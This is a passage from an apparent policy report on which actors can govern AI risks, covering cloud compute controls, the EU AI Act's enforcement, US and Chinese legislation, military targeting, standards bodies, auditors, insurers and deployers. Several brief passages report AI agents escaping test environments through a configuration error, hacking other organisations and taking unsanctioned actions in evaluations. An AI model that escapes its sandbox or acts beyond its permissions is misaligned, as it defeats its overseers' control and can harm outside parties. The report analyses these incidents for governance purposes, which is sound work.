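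None of the mechanisms was rated adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state, and 17 were rated inadequate. Most of them need the cooperation of whoever runs the model, and a state can run a model on its own machines and switch the mechanisms off. The ratings are mostly one researcher's judgements. A second person checked seven of the readiness ratings, agreed on five and was one step more cautious on the other two. But the result for states doesn't depend much on the exact ratings, because a state that uses its own machines has no account for a cloud company to close.

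### Privacy and concentrated power

Cloud customers include hospitals, newspapers and political campaigns, and many encrypt their data so the provider cannot read it. In the law article *Compute Monitoring*, Lu (2025) compares proposals to monitor compute with the long dispute over whether technology companies should build "backdoors" into encryption for the police. Lu argues monitoring raises serious problems under the US Constitution if it requires access to encrypted data or forces companies to create a way to decrypt it.

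Supporters of compute governance reply that they mostly want billing and usage records, and only for the very largest customers. This reply is fairly convincing for training but less so for models in use, because the thing to monitor may be one person's question. Ansari observes that checking individual requests is legally closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting. So the more that dangerous abilities come from how people run a model, the harder it will be to govern them through compute without invading people's privacy.

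Control over chips could also give too much power to whoever has it. A government that could switch off chips remotely might use that power against a rival country or its own critics, and hackers might gain the same ability. Countries that import chips would have good reason to refuse any that can be switched off this way. One proposed safeguard would require several governments to approve each shutdown, but Sastry and colleagues warn that giving many parties a veto can also block things that nearly everyone wants. They advise leaving consumer hardware alone, reviewing the controls often, and keeping them for harms too large to remedy with compensation afterwards.

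Heavy restrictions may also make control over chips less effective. Companies that can't buy the best chips have more reason to make do with weaker ones or to develop their own. Ansari cites a model of export controls by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict controls backfire by speeding up innovation in the rival country, while lax ones are easy to evade.

### Why experts and compute researchers disagree

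The experts Saeri and colleagues surveyed gave infrastructure providers comparatively little responsibility for most AI risks, while Heim and colleagues would give cloud providers a central role. They differ partly because they were considering different risks. The survey included many that data centre operators cannot detect, whereas Heim and colleagues focused mainly on the most capable models.

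Providers have most of this leverage only when a state requires them all to act. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four cloud providers each have a quarter of the customers who might train a dangerous model. Each provider could stop 80% of its own, but nine-tenths of the prevented harm would return because those customers would move to the other three. A provider acting alone would have a leverage of 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.02, and would lose a lot of business. If a law bound all four and only a fifth of the harm returned, through providers abroad, their combined leverage would be 1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

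Sastry and colleagues don't think cloud companies should decide who gets access to computing power, because the companies profit from granting it. They would prefer governments to make the rules and the companies to carry them out. On this view, a cloud provider has great power over who trains the largest models, but the responsibility for using that power belongs mainly to governments.

Providers do have duties that don't depend on government orders. They can protect the model weights on their machines and use less energy, and better security won't drive customers to a rival. The experts' higher ratings for environmental harm and security flaws fit this.

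## Risks that states can govern

A state can order a cloud company to close an account or a developer to retrain a model, but it seldom does these things itself. Its influence over most AI risks is indirect and limited by what those companies can do. A state can do the most when a company can prevent a harm but has no reason to, or when the harm comes from how economic gains are distributed. It also has direct influence over its own army, police and public offices, though it may not want to use that influence.

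### Matching the tool to the risk

| Tool | Whose behaviour it changes | Risks it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing (approval before release) | Developers | Harms too large to repair, such as loss of control | The regulator has to recognise a dangerous model |
| Liability | Developers and deployers | Accidents with a known victim and cause | No company can pay for a catastrophe |
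| Disclosure | Developers | Dangers that only the company knows about | Somebody else has to act on the information |
| Procurement | Companies that sell to governments | Faults in products that governments buy | Other customers may get a worse version |
| Competition law | Large technology companies | Concentrated power | More competitors can mean a faster race |
| Tax and labour policy | Employers and investors | Unemployment and inequality | Companies can move their profits abroad |
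| Criminal law | People who misuse AI | Fraud and other deliberate harm | Offenders may be anonymous or abroad |

Liability works better for a faulty loan model than for a catastrophe. Suppose a developer is worth $50 billion, and its new model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, so society would gain from a $1 billion safeguard that removed the risk. But the developer can't lose more than it is worth. Its own expected loss is 1% of $50 billion, or $500 million, so its shareholders would be better off without the safeguard.

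Licensing avoids this problem because the developer needs approval before any damage can occur. However, the regulator's decision depends on its tests, which may not reliably predict how AI systems behave in real use.

When the police can't find the people who misuse AI, a state can still ban the product. From 2 December 2026, the EU bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexually explicit content showing people who haven't consented, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A company that sells such a system is easier to punish than an anonymous user because it has an office and a bank account.

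Most prohibitions still concern what people do with AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no leading developer. It identifies 127 prohibitions in laws, guidance and draft bills, of which 90 concern a use of AI, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. A state can test for a capability before release, but it can punish a use only after somebody attempts it. More than half of the prohibitions (56%) don't specify who would notice a breach.

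### Jobs, inequality and concentrated power

Suppose a bookkeeper costs a firm $50,000 a year in wages and $10,000 in payroll tax, and an AI agent can do the same work for $55,000. The firm saves $5,000 by replacing the bookkeeper. If the government taxed profits instead of payroll, the bookkeeper would be $5,000 cheaper than the agent and might keep the job. But once the agent costs only $5,000, no likely change in payroll tax will save the job. The government then has to deal with the bookkeeper's lost income, for example by taxing the firm's higher profits to pay for unemployment benefits or retraining.

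Making the agent safer does not protect the bookkeeper's job and may put it at greater risk, because an agent that never invents a receipt is a better replacement than one that sometimes does. If a developer refused to sell agents for bookkeeping, employers would buy them from a rival, so substitution would be close to 1.

AI laws mostly don't address job losses caused by AI. The EU's AI Act treats recruitment software as high-risk, which may eventually help a bookkeeper rejected by a biased model, but not one whose occupation has disappeared. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds the Act lacking on both sharing the benefits of AI agents and the fairness of their decisions. This is a reasonable criticism of the Act as a complete policy for AI, but finance and labour ministries already have better tools for sharing the benefits.

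Competition authorities can block mergers, or stop a company from using its control of chips or cloud services to shut out rivals. They have only begun to apply these powers to AI. In 2024 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority committed to monitoring partnerships between companies that build foundation models. Concentrated power gets little attention in other AI rules. Among provisions on assessing risks, Schwab and colleagues found 21 that covered fundamental rights and only five that covered the concentration of power.

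Competition policy may also increase other risks. Splitting a dominant developer in two would reduce its power, but it would add a competitor to the race and give regulators another company to inspect. Competition law could also stop rival developers from agreeing to delay a dangerous model, since an agreement not to sell a product resembles a cartel. To allow such agreements, legislators would have to write a safety exemption and keep companies from abusing it.

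Tax policy is difficult because the jobs lost to AI and the profits from it may be in different countries. If an American company's AI agents replace bookkeepers in another country, that country's government can't easily tax the company's profits. It can tax sales of AI services within its borders, but local businesses will probably pay part of that tax through higher prices.

### The EU's powers and its staff

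The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers of increasing severity. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents from a developer. If these aren't enough, it can evaluate the model, with access to the source code. Finally, it can require the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market.

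The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, 3% would be more than €9 billion. The Commission can also make a developer's promises legally binding, which could resolve a case without years of litigation.

These powers are strong, but they mostly apply after a developer has made its own choices. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the Act does not require a regulator to approve AI systems before they go on sale. The code of practice for general-purpose models, which 24 developers have signed, lets each choose the safeguards it considers "appropriate". The Commission can fine a company that refuses to cooperate, but it needs national authorities to enter a building by force.

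Help Net Security reports that the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as a bank's loan model, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. National authorities will enforce most of these rules, and they may have trouble deciding which systems the rules cover. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study of 106 uses of AI in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40%.

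The AI Office also needs enough staff to use its powers. The unit that would evaluate models has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the office was adding 38 people to monitor companies. Christoph mentions a recommendation of at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The office can hire outside help, and has a contract with METR for advice on assessing loss of control. Even so, a small team that depends on documents from the companies it supervises could easily miss what those companies have missed.

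The office has started to use its powers. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the agents that had broken out of tests and hacked other organisations. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission would confirm only that it was assessing their replies.

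The Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and the agents escaped during testing. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks properly, but *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute this. If the research exemption covers much of what happens inside a developer, the Commission will have the least authority over models' internal use, which Anthropic considers the more likely source of catastrophic harm. The Commission would at least know that the model existed, because developers must notify it when they expect a model in training to cross the threshold for systemic risk.

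### The United States and China

The US Congress has not passed a comparable law. Its members had put forward three major proposals by 4 December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares the three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

The proposals differ in the regulatory tools they would add. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

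The SAFE AI Act comes closest to covering what developers do internally, since its evaluators could start work before a product launch. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra within about two months of each other, so several generations of models might come out before the regulator begins work.

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Strong AI legislation has become much more likely, according to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, November 2026), though it would still need President Trump's signature. Trump has dismissed the existential risks of AI as a "hoax" (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

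For now, state laws matter more. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and its duties relate to "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents". California has unusual leverage for a state because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters there. But Schwab and colleagues cite research that found gaps in the law. Developers don't have to report near misses, and the law has no way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report. An agent that escapes a test environment without hurting anyone might therefore go unreported, although a regulator would want that kind of warning.

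China's economic planning agency said on 3 November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, as ifeng (November 2026) reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. The plan is not yet law, but China already has narrower rules, including 2023 measures on generative AI services for the public.

A Chinese law could affect the misuse of open-weight models more than anything the EU or the US does. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are all Chinese, and an order to test a model or remove dangerous skills must reach the developer before it publishes the weights. A Chinese order could bind all three companies, which would leave attackers with fewer alternatives than when only Moonshot removed hacking skills. Attackers could still use models these companies have already published, or new ones from other countries.

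### States without leading developers

Most countries have no leading AI developer for their government to license. Schwab and colleagues call the more influential of these countries "AI middle-powers", and the twenty jurisdictions they studied include Britain, Japan, Brazil, Kenya and the EU. They found 136 provisions on evaluating AI or verifying claims about it. Ninety involve self-assessment, in which the company or agency checks its own work, and thirty allow assessment by an independent third party (some allow either). Only six of the 136 are in binding law. Two of those, one in the EU and one in South Korea, apply to the company that built the model.

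These figures are a better guide to what governments have written than to what companies do, because a provision in a strategy paper counts as much as an article in a statute. A document's legal form can also be a poor guide to its effect. Japan's guideline on buying generative AI for government creates no enforceable duty, but it requires suppliers to pass certain checks, and to pass them again after a major update to the model. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey".

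Britain has the reverse of the EU's problem. Its AI Security Institute has considerable technical ability and recorded 19 cases of agents taking unsanctioned action in ten evaluation runs. But companies choose which models to submit, and the institute can't order them to fix anything. Eleven jurisdictions have an evaluation body, but only the EU's can act on its findings.

One advantage of the British arrangement is that developers may share an unreleased model more readily with an institute that can't punish them. But the arrangement depends on developers' goodwill, which may weaken under commercial pressure. The government could keep the institute as it is and give a separate regulator the power to act on the institute's results.

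Governments can also use regulators they already have. In the United Arab Emirates, the central bank's guidance calls for annual outside reviews of the cybersecurity of banks' AI suppliers, and a bank that ignores the guidance risks its licence. This requires no new law, but it covers only banks. Reporting rules borrowed from other fields can miss AI failures. If an agent makes thousands of bad decisions without leaking personal data or interrupting a service, the rules may not require anyone to report it.

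The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from an international organisation based in Beijing, found similar weaknesses in a partly different group of 24 countries. Most had fairly well-prepared institutions, but fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses.

Schwab and colleagues discuss the analyst Anton Leicht, who argues that middle powers should focus on how people deploy AI because they can't realistically constrain the leading developers. This seems right for discrimination, overreliance and faulty products, where a government can deal with a local bank or school. It works less well for loss of control or a cyberattack from abroad, which could harm a country no matter how well it had deployed AI itself.

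A large market can give a state some influence over foreign developers, but probably less than the EU had over data protection. Companies rebuilt their data systems to meet European privacy law, and then had little reason to run weaker ones elsewhere. An AI developer, however, can sell the same model everywhere and write fuller documentation just for Europe. A rule that requires a change to the model itself should have more effect abroad, because keeping separate versions is expensive. Middle powers that want to reduce the most serious risks would therefore do better to agree on a few requirements for models than to ask for more documentation.

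### When the state is the source of the risk

In the American and Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the software company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That averages at least one target every 86 seconds, though several teams can review targets at once. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reports that one strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

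Who was at fault is disputed. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (The Next Web, June 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said a human makes the final decision, but did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

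The military had direct leverage whichever of these accounts is correct. It could have updated its intelligence, acted on the warnings, or given people more time to check each target. If the software was faulty, Palantir or Anthropic might have been better placed to repair it, but the military could still have tested it and chosen not to use it. Amodei's point about the final decision doesn't rule out overreliance, since a person can approve a target simply because the system suggested it.

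The laws described above would do little about such a case. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. South Korea's AI law has a similar exemption and leaves the details to a presidential decree, so the government helps decide which of its own systems are exempt. The World Internet Conference's report leaves out military AI as well.

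States have gone further in restricting their own surveillance. The EU's AI Act prohibits building face-recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately, and restricts police use of live face recognition in public. Most of its prohibitions have conditions, however, and the police may still use live recognition for some purposes, such as finding a missing person. A government that wanted to track its critics could try to stretch these exceptions. If it ran its own models, the safeguards on hosted models would not stop it.

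A state can also add to the danger by racing a rival, for example by subsidising its developers, excusing them from safety rules, or pressing them to release models early. It could stop on its own, but if the rival carried on, much of the risk would remain and the rival might take the lead. This makes a race much harder to govern than a single country's targeting procedures, and it is the reason for treaties and for Britain's proposed international compact.

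### Who can restrain a state

Courts can order a police force to stop using a face-recognition system, and a person the police wrongly arrested has good reason to sue. Military targeting decisions are harder to challenge because much of the evidence is secret, the victims' families may live in the enemy country, and American courts have generally been reluctant to second-guess the military in wartime.

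Legislatures are probably in a stronger position because they control military funding. Congress could withhold part of the Pentagon's budget until it released its findings on Minab, or require a minimum level of human review before each strike. The Pentagon can't easily find another source of funds. But a majority that supports a war may not want to know how the military is fighting it.

Allies can put real pressure on a state that depends on them by refusing to share intelligence or lend their bases. They will only do so if they object to what the state is doing, and Israel, which was fighting in the same war, was unlikely to object.

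A supplier can write limits into its contract, such as a ban on using its model to select targets without human review. The military may then buy from a less demanding company or use an open-weight model. The supplier also has to know when the military breaks the contract, and Amodei's uncertainty about Minab suggests that Anthropic could not see enough to tell. A supplier that wanted more leverage would need access to records of how the military used its model. The military would have good reasons to keep many of them secret, but an inspector with security clearance could examine them and report to the legislature.

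## What standards bodies, auditors and insurers can govern

Legislatures and regulators rarely have enough staff to work out what a careful AI company should do, or to check that every company does it. They often leave the details to standards bodies and the checking to auditors. Insurers do some of both, because careless customers cost them money. The leverage of all three is mainly indirect, since it depends on a law, a customer or a court giving companies a reason to follow their recommendations.

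### How a voluntary standard gains force

A standard is a document that sets out an agreed way of doing or measuring something, such as encrypting a message. Following one is normally voluntary. But suppose a company sells banks a model for sorting loan applications, and a standards body publishes a standard on testing such models for bias. The company might follow it for several reasons:

- A law may presume that anyone who follows the standard meets the law's own, vaguer requirements.
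- Banks may refuse to buy from a supplier that doesn't follow it.
- If a rejected applicant sues, the court may treat the standard as evidence of what reasonable care involves. (Following it doesn't guarantee a win, since a whole industry can be careless.)
- An insurer may charge more to cover a company that ignores it.

The standard's author controls none of these, so the same text can be almost compulsory in one country and have no effect in another.

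### The EU's harmonised standards

The EU's AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk AI systems and leaves much of the technical detail to "harmonised standards", an approach the EU has used in other laws since 1985. The European Commission requests the standards from CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. Commission officials attend the meetings and comment on drafts, but don't write the standards.

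In its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission says that it checks the finished standard against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Once the reference is published, and not before, companies that follow the standard benefit from a "presumption of conformity", which means that authorities presume they meet the legal requirements it covers.

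The Commission made its first request in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025, which CEN and CENELEC missed. It then extended the deadline. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) gives the new date as August 2025, while the Council of the EU gives it as August 2026. Most of the standards were late under either deadline.

By October 2026 only one standard was in force, and the others were still in development. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July, and the presumption of conformity took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that the standard covers the quality management system required by Article 17 of the Act, meaning a company's arrangements for governing, documenting and controlling its AI systems throughout their lives.

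Part of the delay comes from the number of people who have to agree. In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Smith describes heated debates among hundreds of experts and a tension between speed and technical quality. Smith adds that the EU wants standards in areas that have no established good practice to write down.

The EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems partly because two private organisations, which can't compel anyone, hadn't finished the standards. The rules for a bank's loan model, for example, were delayed by 16 months, to December 2027. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reports that the Commission is drafting interim guidelines in case the standards miss the new date too.

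The Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. Developers can follow the code of practice, but doing so doesn't give them a presumption of conformity.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI, published in December 2023. To get a certificate, a company hires an outside body to check that it has suitable policies, clear responsibilities, and procedures for assessing risks and correcting problems. The certificate does not show that any particular model is safe, accurate or fair. A certified bank could still use a loan model that wrongly rejects applicants if its procedures failed to catch the fault.

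The certificate also doesn't bring a presumption of conformity with Article 17. The Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable because it has a different aim and a different concept of risk. ISO's management standards usually treat risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the AI Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. A biased loan model might pose little risk to the lender's objectives if rejected applicants seldom complain, but a serious risk of harm to those applicants. The two approaches overlap somewhat, since ISO/IEC 42001 also requires companies to assess effects on other people.

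EN 18286 fits the Act better, but it too covers how a company manages its work, and a well-managed company can still produce a bad model.

### Which risks suit standards

Standards work best for risks that are measurable, recurring and shared by many firms. The energy use of data centres is a good example, because every cloud company faces it daily and can measure it in the same units.

Bias in loan models is harder for standards bodies to govern. It recurs and many banks share it, but people disagree about how to measure it. A bank could approve the same share of applicants from two groups, or it could require the same predicted chance of repayment from everyone. If repayment rates differ between the groups, it usually can't do both. A standard can specify how to calculate either measure, but the engineers on a standards committee have no special authority to choose between them.

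Standards are poorly suited to new and fast-changing dangers. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, warn that rigid standards for testing general-purpose models could do harm. For example, Meta tested whether its Llama 3 model would comply with harmful requests, but didn't account for users cheaply removing the safeguards by fine-tuning. If a standard had required this test, developers could have passed it and still missed the danger. Test questions can also leak into training data, which makes a good score less meaningful. Paskov and colleagues therefore proposed a permanent group of independent researchers to keep the standards up to date. That seems necessary, given that the EU took over three years to bring its first AI standard into force.

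Even a new danger may arise partly from ordinary mistakes. In 2026, Anthropic's models and Kimi K3 got out of their test environments through an opening left by a configuration error. A standard could require testers to confirm that an environment is closed before every run. This is easy to check, and every tester needs to do it. Such a requirement could have prevented those break-ins even if nobody understood why the models behaved so recklessly, but it wouldn't stop a model that can break out of a properly closed environment.

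### Cryptography in late 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) does not name the algorithms, and the companies are withholding their methods. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (The Record, December 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency considers the discovery new and valid, and that it concerns algorithms now in use.

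The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. The findings also do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance, according to a Financial Times report described in *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048...* (Bloomingbit, December 2026).

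Five days earlier, Anthropic had published separate results on lattices, the mathematical structures behind two of the post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. One result was a new quantum attack on certain lattice problems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026) that the attack doesn't break either standard. The group expected the attack to improve but advised organisations to keep switching to post-quantum cryptography.

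NIST, the American standards body, published ML-KEM and ML-DSA in 2024, after a public competition that began in 2016. It was preparing for quantum computers, not for AI systems that are good at mathematics, so it was partly luck that a remedy for the newly found weaknesses was ready before anyone knew about them. Although the discovery was sudden, the remedy suits a standard well because engineers can check whether a network uses ML-KEM, and the same replacement works for many networks. NIST has also standardised a signature method that doesn't rely on lattices, in case attacks on lattice-based methods improve.

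The difficulty is getting networks to adopt the new standards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the standards prevent 90% of the harm on any network that adopts them, that 30% of networks have adopted them, and that all networks are equally exposed. The standards then reduce the total harm by 27%. Perfect standards would reduce it by 30%, but doubling adoption would reduce it by 54%. The real gain would be smaller if attackers moved to networks that hadn't switched. Switching also can't protect messages that attackers have already recorded and may decrypt later.

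NIST therefore has less influence now than the people who run networks and the agencies that can press them to move faster. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the switch. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which knew about the weaknesses before almost anyone else, have scheduled their own switch for the first half of 2027.

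### Companies that write their own rules

Critics say companies have too much influence over the AI standards that apply to them. *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025), a report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, identified 143 members of the European committee that writes the AI standards. Of these, 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55%. The group argues that large technology companies favour light rules that are difficult to enforce, and that this matters more than usual because the standards concern fundamental rights.

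The Commission replies that writing technical requirements takes industry expertise, and that companies are the main users of those requirements. It also cites a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the committee's experts. The two counts may differ because some consultants call themselves independent, but outsiders can't easily check this because the committee's member list doesn't give employers and the Commission says it has no official figures. In November 2026 the Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the process more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

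The standards committee doesn't have the final word. The Commission can refuse to publish a reference to a weak standard, and member states and the European Parliament can object later. The Commission's rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 shows that it will sometimes refuse. But it can't rewrite the technical content, and every refusal adds to the delay. The AI Act allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications" instead, though the Commission told the Ombudsman it had no current plans to do so. Having a draft ready for use would make its threat to refuse a standard more convincing.

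Industry influence is probably least harmful when a standard settles an engineering question and most harmful when the standard decides how much bias or danger the public should accept. Secrecy can damage trust in even a sound technical standard. The NSA supplied unexplained numbers for an American cryptography standard adopted in 2000, and some people suspected a backdoor. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* showed that the numbers came from an ordinary random number generator started from the clock. Publishing an explanation with the standard could have prevented about 25 years of suspicion.

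### What auditors need

Auditors can refuse to endorse a company's claims, but they can't repair a model or stop its release. Their leverage depends on what they can see, whether they are free to report it, and whether a regulator, customer or insurer acts on the report.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI developers. At level 1, the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly assess individual systems. Level 2, the near-term goal for the most advanced developers, gives auditors more confidential information and covers the company as a whole. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so a clean audit today cannot rule out that a company has hidden something important.

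They also want audit findings to expire when a model or its safeguards change enough to undermine those findings. To protect auditors' independence, they propose disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, and a body to supervise auditors.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, November 2026) found that leading developers still largely control who tests their systems, what is tested, who pays and what becomes public. Anthropic and OpenAI had committed in September to giving outside evaluators "employee-like" privileges inside their companies. This should improve access, but Kalkar and colleagues worry that evaluators who work on a developer's terms will end up serving its purposes.

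A new Illinois law will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit of catastrophic risks every year from 2028. California will officially recognise qualified verification organisations, but its new law doesn't require anyone to use them.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole companies, while Kalkar and colleagues want each finding to apply only to a specific system and use. They have different risks in mind. An auditor who looks only at a finished product will miss poor security or dangerous internal use. But an audit of the developer can't show whether a bank's loan model treats applicants fairly, because that also depends on how the bank uses it.

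Auditors also need access that lasts. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) studies 12 African evaluation projects and three joint tests by a network of government AI safety institutes. It distinguishes control over a test's design from control over the computers, data, funding and model access the test needs. In the African projects, evaluators who controlled only the design were never more than partly independent. In one joint test, Kenyan researchers wrote tasks on fraud and phishing and translated material into Kiswahili, but there is no record that they ran the models. The sample is small, and because it comes from published documents, it may miss informal arrangements. Still, an auditor in California who depends on a developer's goodwill has a similar weakness, since the developer may not renew access after a critical report.

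### What insurers need

Suppose 1,000 firms use AI agents to make payments, and each has a 2% chance a year of losing $1 million through an agent's mistake. The expected loss is $20,000 a year per firm, so an insurer might charge that plus its costs. If a second check on payments halves the chance of a loss, the insurer can reduce the premium by $10,000. A firm that paid $6,000 for the check would then save money, so the insurer can make firms safer without requiring the check.

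To do this, the insurer has to know that the chance is 2% and that the check halves it. Insurers normally estimate such figures from past claims, but claims involving last year's models may be a poor guide to this year's. Audits and incident reports could provide some of the missing information.

The losses may also arrive together. If all 1,000 firms use the same model and a shared fault causes the losses, there might be $1 billion of claims in one year out of fifty and none in the others. The average is still $20 million a year, but the insurer now needs enough money to survive the bad year. It may instead exclude AI from its policies, which leaves it with no premium to adjust and much less leverage. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests for such exclusions, and to require the frontier developers they buy from to carry explicit cover for AI risks.

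*Insuring Emerging Risks From AI*, a report from the Institute for Law & AI, recommends compulsory insurance for some uses of AI and strict liability, which applies regardless of fault, for some harms. For catastrophes too large to insure, it proposes wider use of punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim. A court could award them after a smaller accident that might easily have been a catastrophe, so that the developer pays for some of the risk while it still has the money. This would give developers a reason to reduce catastrophic risks, but only if smaller accidents of the same kind happen first and reach a court.

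## What deployers, users and defenders can govern

A hospital that uses an AI model to decide which patients to see first is a deployer. A doctor there who asks a chatbot about a drug is a user. A defender is anyone who protects something that AI could help people attack, so the hospital is also a defender because criminals could use AI to break into its records. Software maintainers, banks and companies that make DNA to order are defenders too.

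Deployers, users and defenders all come after the developer, but they can reduce different risks. Deployers have the most influence over harms that depend on where and how a model is used, such as discrimination. Users have less influence than the phrase "user choice" suggests. Defenders can reduce the harm from misuse without controlling the model, so they are especially valuable once developers have lost that control.

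### What deployers can see

In 2025 Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending machine business in the company's office. Gardhouse and colleagues report that Claude sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to employees who asked, and offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Months later, a newer version with a second AI agent as its "CEO" did much better in Anthropic's offices. But the same system lost more than $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

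Success in the developer's office did not reliably predict what would happen in someone else's, and the same is true of more serious uses. A developer can test a loan model on sample data, but the bank knows who applies, who repays, who complains and how often its staff overrule the model. The bank can change the score an applicant needs, send doubtful cases to a person, or stop using the model.

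The bank's coverage of discrimination against its own applicants is close to 1. Substitution is low, as it is when a developer corrects an accidental bias. But the bank's leverage is limited to its own customers unless it tells the developer what it has found.

The EU's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, and monitor the system. If they have reason to think it poses a risk, they must tell the provider and suspend its use. A bank that uses such a system to score borrowers must also assess the effects on people's rights before it starts using it. These duties suit what a deployer knows, but they rely heavily on the provider's instructions, so a bank that follows bad instructions will still have a bad system. Gardhouse and colleagues expect AI agents to widen the gaps between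 what model providers, system providers and deployers know.

Published research doesn't fill these gaps. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, examined papers on generative AI published by five leading companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with high-stakes topics such as medical and financial uses, persuasion or misinformation. These figures are rough because they rely on keywords in titles and abstracts, and the companies may have done more research since then. Strauss and colleagues also note that a model reached through an API may lack many of the safeguards in the developer's own app. They found little or no published research on how well deployers replace those safeguards.

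### Responsibility without control

Suppose a bank tells an AI agent to reduce late repayments, and the agent decides on its own to phone customers at midnight. Reed and colleagues argue that this breaks an assumption behind most regulation, that a regulated firm can foresee and control the risks of its work. An agent's behaviour may also drift as it deals with more people, and it may recruit other agents the bank doesn't know about.

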